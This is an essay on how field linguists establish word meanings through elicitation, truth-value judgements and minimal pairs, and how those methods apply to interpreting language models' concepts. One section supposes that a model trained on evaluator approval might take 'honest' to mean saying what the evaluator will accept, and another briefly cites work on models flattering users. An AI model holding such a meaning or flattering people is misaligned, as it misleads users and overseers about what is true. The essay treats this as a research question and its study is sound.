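# How field linguists fix word meanings, and what their methods can show about the concepts of language models

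## What it takes to fix a meaning, and where a model's concepts might be found

Field linguists describe languages that have no dictionary or grammar yet, and much of their work is finding out what words mean. They listen to speakers, question them and show them things. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar task. A model can write "justice" or "triangle" in fluent English, but its fluency does not establish what the word, or the pattern of numbers inside the model as it writes, stands for. Linguists have worked on their version of this problem for over a century. Interpretability, the branch of machine learning that examines the insides of models, is much newer. Whether the linguists' methods also work on models depends first on what counts as fixing a meaning.

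### A word and a hopping animal

Suppose a linguist in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, watches a kangaroo hop past and hears a speaker of Dalabon say *kahmawudmawudmû*. Evans and Sasse (2007), in *Searching for meaning in the Library of Babel*, translate the word as roughly "it hops, in the fashion of a male antilopine wallaroo" (a wallaroo is one of the larger kangaroos). Dalabon has separate verbs for the hopping of almost every kind of kangaroo and wallaby, and even for males and females. The linguist's obvious guesses, "kangaroo" and "it hops", both fit the scene, but the first names the animal rather than its movement and the second is far too broad.

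Grammar helps a little. The prefix *kah-* and the suffix *-mû* usually mark a verb, which counts against "kangaroo", although the Dalabon word for a waterfall also has the form of a verb. A photograph or a caged animal may elicit the noun *kurdubu*, but the linguist must then find out whether it means animal, kangaroo or something narrower. It means a male antilopine wallaroo; the female is *karndayh*. No single act of pointing can settle such questions, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine drew a general thesis about translation from this difficulty. Evans and Sasse recommend gathering more and more examples around the edges of the word's range and comparing it with words close to it in meaning. Even their own gloss doesn't specify whether a hunter goes by the rhythm of the hop, its heaviness, its path or its sound.

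Linguists call the speaker who supplies sentences and judgements a consultant. The linguist and consultant discuss the language under study in a contact language, which they both speak. For Dalabon, this was English together with Kriol, an English-based creole. The linguist has the most direct access to a word's extension, the set of things the word applies to. Majid (2012), in *A guide to stimulus-based elicitation for semantic categories*, distinguishes extension from intension, the abstract meaning that determines the extension and is reflected in the word's relations to other words, such as its synonyms, its opposites and the broader terms that include it.

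Seeing only some of the things a word applies to can badly mislead a linguist about its meaning. Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has a word *hói* that an earlier researcher had translated as "roughly one". In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) put spools of thread in front of speakers and asked how many there were. Six speakers saw the pile grow from one spool to ten, and all six used *hói* for a single spool. From these answers alone, "one" would have looked like a sound translation. But when four speakers saw the pile shrink from ten to one, *hói* was used for as many as six spools. Frank and colleagues concluded that the word is relative, closer to "few" or "fewer". The groups were tiny, but only the order of presentation had changed, and a shift from one spool to six is hard to attribute to chance.

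Linguists can also study meaning through whole sentences, by testing when they are true. *Investigating the foundations of meaning in a xenolanguage* (McKenzie 2022) adopts the philosopher David Lewis's view that to know what a sentence means is to know its truth conditions, that is, how the world would have to be for it to be true. A translation can sound right and still get these wrong. For example, the nearest English equivalent of Pirahã *báaiso* is "whole". *Cultural Constraints on Grammar and Cognition in Pirahã* (Everett 2005) describes an exchange in which someone says that a foreigner will buy the *báaiso* anaconda skin. Somebody takes a piece of the skin, the foreigner buys the rest, and speakers still affirm that he bought the *báaiso* thing. An English speaker who had seen the piece taken could not honestly say he bought the "whole" thing. This is only one reported exchange, and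 the speakers may have meant all of what was left for sale, so it illustrates the kind of evidence that matters but doesn't settle what the word means.

A sentence's meaning also determines when it is appropriate to use, which linguists call felicity, and not only when it is true. Gitksan, a language of British Columbia, has a plain future and a progressive future, somewhat like English "I'll bring bread" and "I'm going to bring bread". In *Semantic fieldwork*, Matthewson (2022) reports a test in which a host has just said that nobody has offered to bring fry bread to a dinner. The consultant accepted the plain future as a reply but rejected the progressive as inappropriate, because it announces a plan and makes no offer. A truth-value judgement is a speaker's verdict that a sentence is true or false in a described situation, and a felicity judgement is a verdict that it is or is not appropriate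 there. Matthewson holds that neither judgement is meaningful without the situation, and that a complete piece of data consists of an expression, a context, a speaker's response to a stated task and some information about the speaker.

### Three places to look in a model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The easiest place to look for a model's meaning is therefore the word it outputs, which is the same kind of evidence as a consultant's utterance.

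Many recent models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These words are output tokens too, but the model uses them in its later steps as well as presenting them to a reader, and training can shift them away from ordinary usage.

A language model produces each word from its internal state. The model consists of layers, and at each layer and each token its state is a long list of numbers, called the activation. Each position in the list is roughly a neuron. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of attempts to describe neurons in words, explains that neurons mostly don't stand for one thing each. A model packs more concepts into its state than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to many unrelated inputs. In the best-known attempt, researchers had GPT-4 describe every neuron of the older model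 GPT-2 XL, then had a model predict from each description when the neuron would fire. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of 1. A poor description also lowers the score, so this result somewhat overstates how many neurons lack a single meaning.

Most researchers now look for features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that they take to represent one property or concept. If *x* is an activation and *v* a direction of length one, the product *x·v* gives the strength of the feature at that token. Three tools recur in this work:

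- A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples. The researcher collects activations from texts that do and do not mention cats, say, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·x* + *b* comes out positive for the cat texts only.
- A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on, and rewrites each activation as a sum *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, in which nearly all the *a*'s are zero. Somebody still has to work out what each direction stands for.
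- An intervention changes the state. The researcher replaces *x* with *x* + *cv*, where *c* sets the size of the push, lets the model run on, and checks whether its output changes as the interpretation predicts.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces a confusion in the field over the word "feature". Some researchers use it for a direction inside the model, and others for a property in the text, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and what it represents the content. Engineering work can find a vehicle, but it takes a further argument to say what fixes its content, so that a direction represents cats and not cat-shaped things. The linguist needs the same argument to say what *kurdubu* means.

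### What it means to track a human concept

A model's word tracks a human concept if three things hold:

- The model applies the word to the same cases as people do, unusual cases included.
- The word licenses the same inferences.
- The internal state that produces the word responds to the same property that people respond to.

People ordinarily judge whether they mean the same thing by a word by checking whether they apply it to the same cases. Nobody can observe what another person means by "cat", but as McKenzie points out, if two speakers always agreed on which objects were cats, we would have every reason to think they meant the same thing. Real speakers disagree a little about marginal cases and still communicate, so a fair test for a model is whether its judgments stay within the range of human disagreement.

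Unusual cases matter because two meanings can agree on every case seen so far. Cordella and Cappelli (2026), in *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, measured how often this misleads a learner. They invented a small vocabulary for a world of 32 scenes that differed in shape, colour, motion and number, and wrote a program that had to recover each word's meaning from a speaker's descriptions. When the program tested its guesses on scenes picked at random, it settled on at least one false meaning in 12 of 50 runs. When it chose scenes on which its remaining guesses disagreed, it did so in none. The result is about how to choose test cases, because the speaker in these runs was a script that followed the vocabulary perfectly and there were only 32 possible meanings, whereas a real word has no finite list of candidate meanings.

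Inference is a separate requirement because someone can apply a word to the right pictures and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. An English speaker concludes from "he bought the whole skin" that no piece is missing; if Everett's account is right, *báaiso* does not support that conclusion. Someone who learns that an animal is a *kurdubu* can conclude that it is male, but someone who had learned the word as "wallaroo" would miss this even after labelling a hundred males correctly.

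The requirement on the internal state guards against a model succeeding for the wrong reason. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, recall an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Its labels looked fine on pictures like those it was trained on. Probes and sparse autoencoders do not rule out this kind of error by themselves. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) notes of its own findings that a property a probe can read off may accompany a decision without helping to cause it, and that a direction from a sparse autoencoder need not match any human concept. The paper also calls for generalisation to new systems of rules, robustness across domains and models, and a causal role in the model's judgements.

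Evidence about the internal state behind a model's use of a word would add little if the model handled every possible case and inference correctly, but no one tests every case. Linguists work without such evidence when they study human consultants. McKenzie compares the linguist to an optometrist, who never sees what the patient sees but prescribes good lenses based on the patient's answers. Because people have similar bodies and upbringings, linguists can reasonably expect agreement on fifty cases to extend to the fifty-first. Rane and colleagues argue that the standard of proof must be higher for a machine because it lacks that common ground. Evidence about the internal state can partly substitute for the common ground, because it bears on what the model will do in cases that nobody has tried.

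### How a model differs from a consultant

Fieldworkers expect to find unfamiliar meanings. The Dalabon word *dalabborrord*, for example, means a place on a tree where branches rub together and where a sorcerer can put a victim's clothes, and no linguist who hears it will assume that English has an equivalent. A model learned its words from human text and uses them in good English, so an investigator may assume that their meanings are familiar and not check.

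In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) show that a model's answers can look familiar and still differ from people's. Using the instructions from an earlier study of people, they asked 21 models to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They then sorted the answers into categories such as bodily experience, emotion, social life and verbal association, and compared each noun's profile with the human one. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, compared with the roughly 0.97 expected between two groups of people, and larger models did no better. The models relied on verbal association, rarely mentioned emotions or inner states, and resembled one another far more than they resembled people.

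The models did much better when asked directly. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or to touch, the best correlation rose to about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. This shows that a model's answers about a word are weak evidence of how it uses that word unprompted. The results don't show that the models apply "justice" to the wrong cases, because a word's first associations are different from the cases it covers.

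A model also shares no surroundings with the investigator. Linguists start on an unknown language largely by pointing, miming, holding up a leaf or drawing in the sand, and even their first word lists rely on experiences common to all people, such as hands, fire and sleep. A model gets its scene as a description, and whoever writes "a kangaroo hops past" has already chosen what to mention. Many models now accept pictures, which helps, but AnderBois and Henderson (2013), in *Linguistically establishing discourse context*, warn that it is hard to tell which part of a picture or video a consultant is attending to. They cite a speaker of Desano, an Amazonian language whose grammar marks how a speaker came to know something. This speaker kept using the hearsay form to describe filmed events. A linguist working with a person in the room can at least notice this and ask about it.

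In other respects, a model is easier to study than a human speaker. Matthewson works on Gitksan, which had roughly 523 fluent speakers in 2018, and on St'át'imcets, with about 98. Most of the work is with a handful of consultants, all older than 60, and continues for years or decades. People get tired and have off days, and Majid notes that repeated questioning can make speakers more willing to accept a sentence. A model can answer each question with no memory of the last one. Cordella and Cappelli carried out more than 400 runs, some with scripted speakers and some with live models, for under five euros in total.

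A thousand answers from one model are closer to one speaker answering a thousand times than to a thousand speakers answering once. Chlapanis and colleagues also found that models resemble one another, so adding a second or third model brings in less independent evidence than adding a second or third person would. The wording of the question matters too. Cordella and Cappelli had to fix a line of their instructions before one model would use their invented words correctly. A human consultant also gives a linguist other clues, such as unprompted comments, hesitation and facial expressions, and a linguist who has known that person for ten years can tell a firm "no" from a polite one.

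The largest difference is that researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal states. No linguist can record the state of mind behind a consultant's *kurdubu*, change one component of it and see whether the word changes too. This is routine with a model whose internals are accessible, and the original stays intact. Chlapanis and colleagues did it on a small scale with Google's Gemma models. They found features that followed human categories such as "social", and showed that pushing the activation along these features made the models list more properties of that kind. But activations come without glosses, so a researcher needs some idea of what a state might mean before testing it. Williams and colleagues argue that such ideas should come from careful study of behaviour, especially in odd cases and at points of breakdown. The natural place to start is therefore the linguist's oldest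 tool, a question put in a well-chosen situation.

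## Judgements in context: asking speakers, and asking models

In elicitation, a linguist collects speakers' responses to prepared material instead of recording spontaneous speech, so much of the work comes before the session. *Semantic elicitation in the field* (Pasquereau 2022) describes the routine used in several years of work on Seri, a language of Mexico with no known relatives. Pasquereau starts from a hypothesis about an expression and writes about ten pairs of a context and a sentence. The hypothesis predicts one answer for half of the pairs and a different answer for the rest. A main consultant helps to translate the sentences and points out anything unintentionally odd. Pasquereau then shuffles these pairs together with pairs for two or three other hypotheses, so that speakers are less likely to guess the topic and settle into a pattern of answers.

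### From a context to a verdict

In one session the context was a race between four groups of three girls, each group on its own track. Pasquereau described it aloud and showed a drawing, then presented the Seri sentence for "The girls ran in groups of three". Consultants choose from a fixed list of answers, which for a truth-value judgement are "true", "lie" and "not a lie but could be more specific". They repeat the sentence if they answer "true" and explain what the lie is if they answer "lie". In this session they answered "true" and added "It's three here, three there". Pasquereau records such comments with the verdict, the date and a code for each speaker.

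The linguist can then keep the sentence and change the situation. In Gitksan, the marker *gat* shows that a speaker knows something only from someone's report. Matthewson describes a test of whether *gat* restricts when the report was made. In one context, Florence had said she would go riding later that day. In the other, she had said she had already gone. Consultants accepted "Florence went riding yesterday" with *gat* in both contexts, which counts against a restriction on the report's timing.

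A refusal is harder to interpret. Seri has special verb forms for repeated action, and Pasquereau wanted to know whether one of these could be used in "Maria wrote a letter", where there is only one letter. Without a context, two speakers accepted the sentence and three refused it. One of the three explained that the verb was plural and so needed several letters, and still refused the sentence when Pasquereau suggested various situations. Later Pasquereau put the sentence to a group, and somebody thought of a very long letter that Maria writes in several stages. The speaker who had given the explanation then accepted the sentence. Members of a group can influence each other, but two speakers who had not judged the sentence before also accepted it in separate sessions over the following week. If Pasquereau had stopped at the first refusals, the description of Seri might have included a false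 rule.

Linguists still ask speakers for judgements mainly because recorded speech doesn't show what speakers would reject. Matthewson's example is whether an evidential, a marker of how the speaker knows something, can attach to a noun phrase. A linguist can build such a sentence and ask a speaker whether it is acceptable. With recordings alone, the linguist must wait for one to turn up, and if none does, cannot tell whether the language forbids it or nobody happened to say it. Small languages rarely have enough transcribed speech to make the second explanation unlikely. Similarly, recordings of *kurdubu* used for males would not establish that speakers refuse it for a female.

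Linguists can ask speakers what a word means, but they should treat a translation as "a clue rather than a result", according to an older rule of Matthewson's quoted by Abramovitz and Močnik (2023) in *Using Matching Tasks in Semantic Fieldwork*. Their own work shows that speakers' answers can depend on how the question is worded. They studied a verb in Koryak, a language of northeastern Russia, that can express saying, thinking, hoping or fearing. When they asked in Russian whether a Koryak sentence could have the same "meaning" as a Russian one, speakers tended to translate it word for word. When they asked whether it could express the same "thought", speakers gave consistent answers, some of them negative.

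It often helps linguists to ask speakers for a situation in which they would say a sentence, and to work out the definitions themselves. Matthewson cites work by Berthelin on a suffix of North Slope Iñupiaq, an Inuit language of Alaska. Berthelin asked a consultant when she would say a sentence that means "Aalaak does have a boat!" The consultant imagined wondering with somebody whether Aalaak had a boat, going to look, and calling back the answer. From many such replies, Berthelin concluded that the suffix marks information that the speaker has just found out and that bears on the earlier conversation.

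### Stimulus, task and response

Bohnemeyer (2011), in *A practical epistemology for semantic elicitation*, analyses elicitation as a stimulus, a task and a response. Spontaneous speech supplies only the response. Asking for a story adds a task, and elicitation adds a stimulus as well. Bohnemeyer distinguishes seven techniques by their kinds of stimulus and response, with examples mostly from Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico.

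| Technique | Stimulus | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association or completion | Words of the studied language | More words of that language | Listing things one can *xot* ("cut"), such as rope, melons or a plank |
| Translation | A sentence in the contact language | A sentence in the studied language | Translating "I have to go" |
| Production in a scenario | A described situation | A sentence that suits it | Saying what a brother will be doing when visitors arrive |
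| Description | A picture, object or video | A sentence about it | Saying where one object is in a drawing |
| Judgement | A sentence, usually with a context | A verdict | Deciding whether Pedro "has sung" if somebody interrupted him |
| Explication | A sentence | A paraphrase or a situation | Thinking of a case in which "the marble went up the plank" is true although only the plank moved |
| Demonstration | A word or sentence | An action | Arranging a rope to show what a word for its position means |

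Bohnemeyer's "golden rule" is that a response becomes evidence only once the linguist knows how the speaker understood the task and the stimulus, and what the speaker meant by the response. For example, Bohnemeyer sorted Yucatec verbs by whether an interrupted action still counts as having been done. In English, someone interrupted while pushing a cart has pushed a cart, but someone interrupted while drawing a circle has not drawn a circle. Most consultants said that Pedro, interrupted while singing, had not sung, which would class singing with drawing a circle. But they had understood the verb in its usual sense of singing a song, and Pedro had not finished one. Speakers may also interpret a picture differently from the linguist. A drawing that Westerners interpret as a horse at full gallop looked to Arrernte children in central Australia like a dead horse lying in the dirt.

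A storyboard gives the speaker context through a series of drawings, with a plot that calls for the expression under study. The consultant tells the story in their own language. Villalpando-Quiñonez (2016), in a review of *Methodologies in Semantic Fieldwork*, summarises a recipe by Burton and Matthewson, which is to introduce the characters, lead up to the situation that needs the expression, repeat that situation, and end with a twist. The plot keeps the context the same for every speaker, and it is less boring than a list of near-identical sentences. But storyboards show only what speakers choose to say, so a linguist who wants to know what they would reject has to ask for judgements afterwards.

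Consultants also draw conclusions from how a task proceeds. *The perils of combining translation tasks and judgment tasks* (Sardinha 2022) describes fieldwork on Kwak'wala, a language of coastal British Columbia with two case markers for the objects of verbs. Sardinha asked consultants for a translation in some context, then swapped the marker in their sentence for the other one and asked whether the new version also made sense. Two of the four consultants accepted some altered sentences and rejected others. The other two came to accept nearly all of them, including one that paired the verb for "afraid" with a marker Sardinha had never heard either of them use with it spontaneously. One of these two began to prefer the altered sentences to her own and remarked, "I always forget a little something".

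All four had at least five years' experience with Sardinha and knew both kinds of task. Sardinha thinks the two speakers took the constant alterations as a sign that their own sentences were wrong. Sardinha proposes either telling consultants beforehand that the linguist changes every sentence and does not know whether the result is any good, or collecting translations and judgements in separate sessions, which takes almost twice as long. The first remedy is plausible but untested with these two speakers, because Sardinha dropped the combined task with them instead of trying it again with a better explanation.

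### Does elicitation produce artificial data?

Some linguists reject elicitation altogether. Matthewson quotes R. M. W. Dixon, who wrote in 2010 that grammatical elicitation "should play no role whatsoever in linguistic fieldwork", and Alexandra Aikhenvald, who endorsed this view in 2018. Aikhenvald wants fieldworkers to rely on naturally occurring texts and conversations. She argues that constructed examples and translations cannot capture a category that the contact language lacks, and that linguists who begin with ideas about what a language should have are liable to impose their own language on it. Her main example is evidentials. She thinks linguists have confused them with markers of doubt or reliability partly because English has no such grammatical category.

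Matthewson replies that a hypothesis is only a starting point that the data can overturn. Translations are a small part of the evidence in this kind of fieldwork, which has repeatedly revealed subtle differences between languages. She also asks English-speaking readers to consider "Jane ate all the cookies and saved two for later". They notice at once that it is odd, and she sees no reason why speakers of other languages couldn't do the same. A reviewer of her paper objected that in this example the question and the sentence are in the same language, while fieldworkers often ask through a contact language. Matthewson grants that a contact language can cause trouble but thinks it unlikely to affect simple judgements of acceptability.

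Matthewson is clearly right about negative evidence, since listening alone will never show that a speaker rejects a sentence. But the charge of artificiality has some merit. The two Kwak'wala speakers did give artificial answers, and one sign of this was that their verdicts did not match the sentences they produced themselves. Storyboards suggest that elicited speech need not sound artificial. Burton and Matthewson asked linguists who were native speakers of Japanese to compare storyboard narratives with spontaneous ones. The linguists judged the two to be similar, and some found the storyboard versions more natural. But this comparison tested storytelling, so it provides little evidence about verdicts on single sentences. A careful linguist will elicit and also check the results against ordinary speech.

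### Two ways to question a model

Researchers can ask a model for a judgement in a prompt, much as they would ask a consultant. They can also measure how probable the model finds the sentence, which has no counterpart in fieldwork. For a sentence of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂, … in a context *C*, the log probabilities of the tokens add up:

log P(sentence | *C*) = log P(*t*₁ | *C*) + log P(*t*₂ | *C*, *t*₁) + …

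A sentence's probability also depends on its length, vocabulary and style, and a false sentence can have a high probability. Researchers therefore compare two sentences that differ in one respect and count the model as correct if it gives the better sentence the higher probability.

Prompting a model and measuring its probabilities directly do not always give the same result. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on six models of the time, including GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judge a sentence on its own, and pick the better of two sentences. For each task, Hu and Levy measured the probabilities directly and tried three styles of prompt. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best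 results. The less a task resembled plain word prediction, the more the prompted answers differed from the probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a model that fails when prompted may still have the knowledge being tested.

Larger models have since become much better at answering such questions. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) gave 17 models, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, what amounts to a fieldworker's judgement task. The two sentences in each of its 282 pairs differ only in which word is stressed. If Larry's Pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else, then "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" is true, but "Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar" doesn't follow. Pasternak marked the stress in eight ways, such as capitals and bold type, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences with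 their answers to two kinds of prompt. One kind asked them to choose the better sentence, and the other asked a yes-or-no question about one sentence at a time.

By the probability measure, every model did better than chance. Small models did badly when prompted, but some larger ones were much more accurate when prompted to choose between the sentences than by the probability measure, and the best reached 95.3%. Yes-or-no questions generally worked less well. Pasternak suspected that the models rarely produce stress marking without being asked to, so that both sentences in a pair were improbable for reasons unrelated to meaning, and tested this by replacing the capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols. Accuracy fell under both methods, but less when the models chose between two sentences. Choosing was now more accurate than the probability measure in 12 of the 34 combinations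 of model and prompt wording, up from 5. Which method is more reliable therefore depends on the size of the model and on how unusual the sentences are.

The permitted answers also matter. If three of five patients improved, people often judge both "the patients improved" and "the patients didn't improve" to be neither completely true nor completely false. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 situations of this kind, with "true", "false" and "neither" as possible answers. No model chose "neither" for both sentences in more than 15% of the situations. Most often the models called the negative sentence false. They rejected both sentences in 61 to 97% of situations, the same pattern that 23 of 25 adults showed in an earlier experiment with only "true" and "false" as options. If the models had been given only those two options, they would have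 looked human. Pasquereau's third option, "not a lie but could be more specific", guards against a similar mistake.

Nakshbandi and colleagues also explained the rule to the models, and the effects resembled those in the Kwak'wala sessions. Yi-1.5 answered "neither" to both sentences in 1% of situations before the explanation and in 56% after it. Llama 3.1 moved the other way, and its rate of calling both sentences false rose from 54% to 99%. All seven models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and most date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But anyone who tests a newer model still has to choose the answer options and the instructions.

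A model's judgements should be compared with people's, which can differ from what a semantic theory predicts. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) tested how models understand the timing of events in stories. For certain events that the story presents as ongoing, models gave the truth-value judgement the theory predicts only 18% of the time, while people gave it 71% of the time. That gap is large, but comparing the models with the theory alone would have made it look larger.

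### Do a model's answers reflect its own knowledge of language?

Linguists trust a consultant's judgements because they assume that these draw on the same knowledge as the consultant's speech. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether the same holds for 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. For each of 1,048 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, they computed the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. They also computed the model's preference when asked which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, using eight wordings of the question. Where the prompt showed both sentences together, they averaged over the two orders.

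The models did well by both measures, but the measures often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was around 0.25. Song and colleagues then tested whether models have special access to their own knowledge. If they do, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of other models, even near-twins that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. On the 294 pairs on which the models differed, the answers showed no such advantage. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result.

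Song and colleagues cannot rule out a positive result with other models, such as larger closed ones. Other studies of self-knowledge have had mixed results. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts, but the advantage did not extend to long answers or to predicting when they would flatter the user. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to how they themselves would respond, but this ability does not transfer easily between tasks. A model can also report on itself correctly by using clues that are available to others. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reported their "temperature", the setting that controls how random their output is. Their answers followed the style of the text they had just written, and another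 model could infer the temperature equally well from the same text.

Prompted judgements are still useful. Pasternak suggests that a prompt tests something like comprehension, because the sentence is part of the input, while probabilities test something like production. Both comprehension and production matter to word meaning, since a speaker who uses a word correctly but misunderstands it when others use it has not fully learned it. If a model's answers and its probabilities diverge for some word, that is a finding about the model that a researcher who reports only one of them will miss.

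### Which safeguards carry over

The method of varying the context needs little change to work for models. Pasternak also ran every pair without its context. The larger models still did slightly better than chance, so part of their score came from sentences that were preferable in any situation. Without this control, the whole score would have seemed to show sensitivity to context.

Fieldworkers and psychologists use fillers, items unrelated to the hypothesis, to hide what they are testing. A model that gets each question in a fresh conversation doesn't need fillers for that purpose. In one long conversation it might need them, for the same reason the Kwak'wala speakers did. Easy items are still useful for checking that a model has understood the task. When Nakshbandi and colleagues told their models to list the members of each group before answering, one model's accuracy on the easy items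 fell to 62%, and the researchers excluded that run from their pooled results.

Pasquereau repeats items with the same speaker, sometimes on a later field trip. Asking a model the same question again with the same settings should give the same probabilities, so it adds no information. A useful repetition changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the two sentences or the wording of the question. Pasternak did this, as did Song and colleagues. The record should also include the model version, the exact prompt and the answer options, which replace the information about speaker and task that Matthewson asks fieldworkers to publish.

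It is less clear what would count as several consultants, since rewording the question for one model is like visiting the same speaker on different days. Near-twins can show whether a result depends on an accident of training, but in the data of Song and colleagues their probabilities were so similar that they too come close to being one speaker. Models from other companies are more independent. Agreement among them would suggest that a use of a word is widespread, but it would not show what this particular model means by the word, just as ten speakers of Seri cannot settle how an eleventh uses one. For a single model, the nearest thing to several consultants is several kinds of evidence that can fail separately: its choices when prompted, its probabilities, its use of the word when nobody asks about it, and its internal states.

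## Minimal pairs: from contrasting sentences to changing a model's internal state

A speaker who rejects a sentence may object to the word under study, to something else in the sentence, or to the story that came before it. To find out which, linguists use a minimal pair, two items that differ in only one respect. If the speaker's verdict changes, the linguist can attribute the change to that difference. The Gitksan test about Florence's riding changed one fact of the context, while the Kwak'wala sessions changed a case marker in the sentence.

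A study of Yucatec Maya by AnderBois crossed the two designs. The language has two versions of "I think it's going to rain", with and without the ending *-e'* after "I think". Earlier descriptions treated the ending as optional, and speakers who translated the sentence from Spanish produced the two versions about equally often. AnderBois suspected that the ending turns "I think" into a background remark, as in English "It's going to rain, I think". AnderBois and Henderson report that seven consultants, who judged both versions after each of two questions, preferred the one with *-e'* after "Is it going to rain?" and the one without it after "Do you think it's going to rain?" Because the preference reversed with the question, a general liking for one version can't explain it.

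The consultants were nearly unanimous when they chose the better version, but when they rated each version separately, some accepted both after either question. Pasternak's models also generally did better when they could choose.

AnderBois asked the questions in Spanish because a Maya question about what somebody thinks has to contain one of the two versions, and speakers might simply have echoed it. The contexts would then have differed in their wording as well as in what the questioner wanted to know, so the pair would no longer have been minimal.

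### Three meanings of "honest"

Minimal pairs are most useful when the researcher has particular rival meanings in mind. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model means by "honest". The model might apply the word to a speaker who says what is true, one who says what they believe, or one who says what the evaluator will accept. It might have learned the third meaning because developers train models partly by rewarding answers that evaluators approve of.

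An engineer tells an inspector, "The valve is closed." The valve may be closed or open, the engineer may or may not believe it is closed, and the inspector may or may not accept the report, which makes eight possible cases. The table gives the answer to "Was the engineer honest?" in each case under each meaning.

| Situation | Says what is true | Says what they believe | Says what the evaluator will accept |
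|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, accurate report; inspector accepts it | yes | yes | yes |
| Lie; inspector rejects it | no | no | no |
| Sincere, accurate report; inspector rejects it | yes | yes | no |
| Lie; inspector accepts it | no | no | yes |
| Sincere mistake; inspector accepts it | no | yes | yes |
| Intended lie that happens to be true; inspector rejects it | yes | no | no |
| Sincere mistake; inspector rejects it | no | yes | no |
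| Intended lie that happens to be true; inspector accepts it | yes | no | yes |

All three meanings give the same verdict on the accepted accurate report and the rejected lie, which are probably the most common cases in ordinary text, but they differ on the other six. Two rows that differ in a single fact form a minimal pair. For example, the accepted accurate report and the accepted mistake differ only in the position of the valve, so if a model's verdict changes between them, it depends on whether the report is true.

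Judgements are never perfectly reliable. Assume that the model gives the answer its meaning dictates 90% of the time, whichever meaning it has. The odds between belief and acceptance then change with each answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(answer | belief) / P(answer | acceptance)

Suppose the inspector rejects a sincere, accurate report and the model calls the engineer honest. That answer has a probability of 0.9 if "honest" is about belief and 0.1 if it is about acceptance. Starting from even odds, this item makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of belief, and a second item with the same result makes them 81 to 1. When the inspector accepts an accurate report, the answer has a probability of 0.9 under both meanings, so even a thousand such items leave the odds unchanged. One in ten separating items will point to the wrong meaning, which is a good reason to use several.

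When truth, belief and acceptance are all candidate meanings, some items separate them better than others. An accurate report that the inspector rejects doesn't distinguish truth from belief, but a sincere mistake that the inspector rejects distinguishes belief from both other meanings, because the engineer counts as honest only under the belief meaning. If the model answers "yes" to that item, the odds for truth, belief and acceptance become 1 : 9 : 1, which gives belief a probability of about 82%. A second such answer raises it to about 98%.

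By the same arithmetic, a high score can hide a wrong meaning. On a test with 95 ordinary questions and five that separate belief from acceptance, a model with the belief meaning would get about 90 right. A model with the acceptance meaning would get about 86 (95 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1). A gap of four questions is hard to tell from luck on a test of that length.

The calculation makes two assumptions that often fail. The first is that errors are independent, but a model that misreads the valve story once may misread every paraphrase of it. The second is that the right meaning is among the three candidates. A fourth meaning, "says what they have good reason to believe", gives the same answers as "says what they believe" in every row, as long as the engineer has checked the valve. To separate those two, the researcher would have to add a case in which the engineer never checked it.

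### Minimal pairs by the thousand

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tests models on basic concepts such as left and right or helping and hindering. Each item combines two contexts with two sentences. In one example, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. The sentences are "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali". A model earns the full point if it finds each sentence more probable after the turn that makes it true than after the other turn, and half a point if it does so for only one sentence. Because the test compares the same sentence in two contexts, how common the sentence is in general doesn't affect the score.

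The test has 4,374 items in 11 domains. The best of 20 open models scored 80%, compared with 95% for people and 50% for guessing. The models averaged 86% on social interactions and 62% on spatial relations. They date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, but two other findings still matter for anyone who writes such items. When Ivanova and colleagues swapped in other names and objects, which should make no difference, some models' scores changed by up to seven points. The models also tended to succeed on the same items as a crude program that only measures how closely the words in a context and a sentence are associated. People's accuracy depended little or not at all on this measure, so word association may explain some of the models' success.

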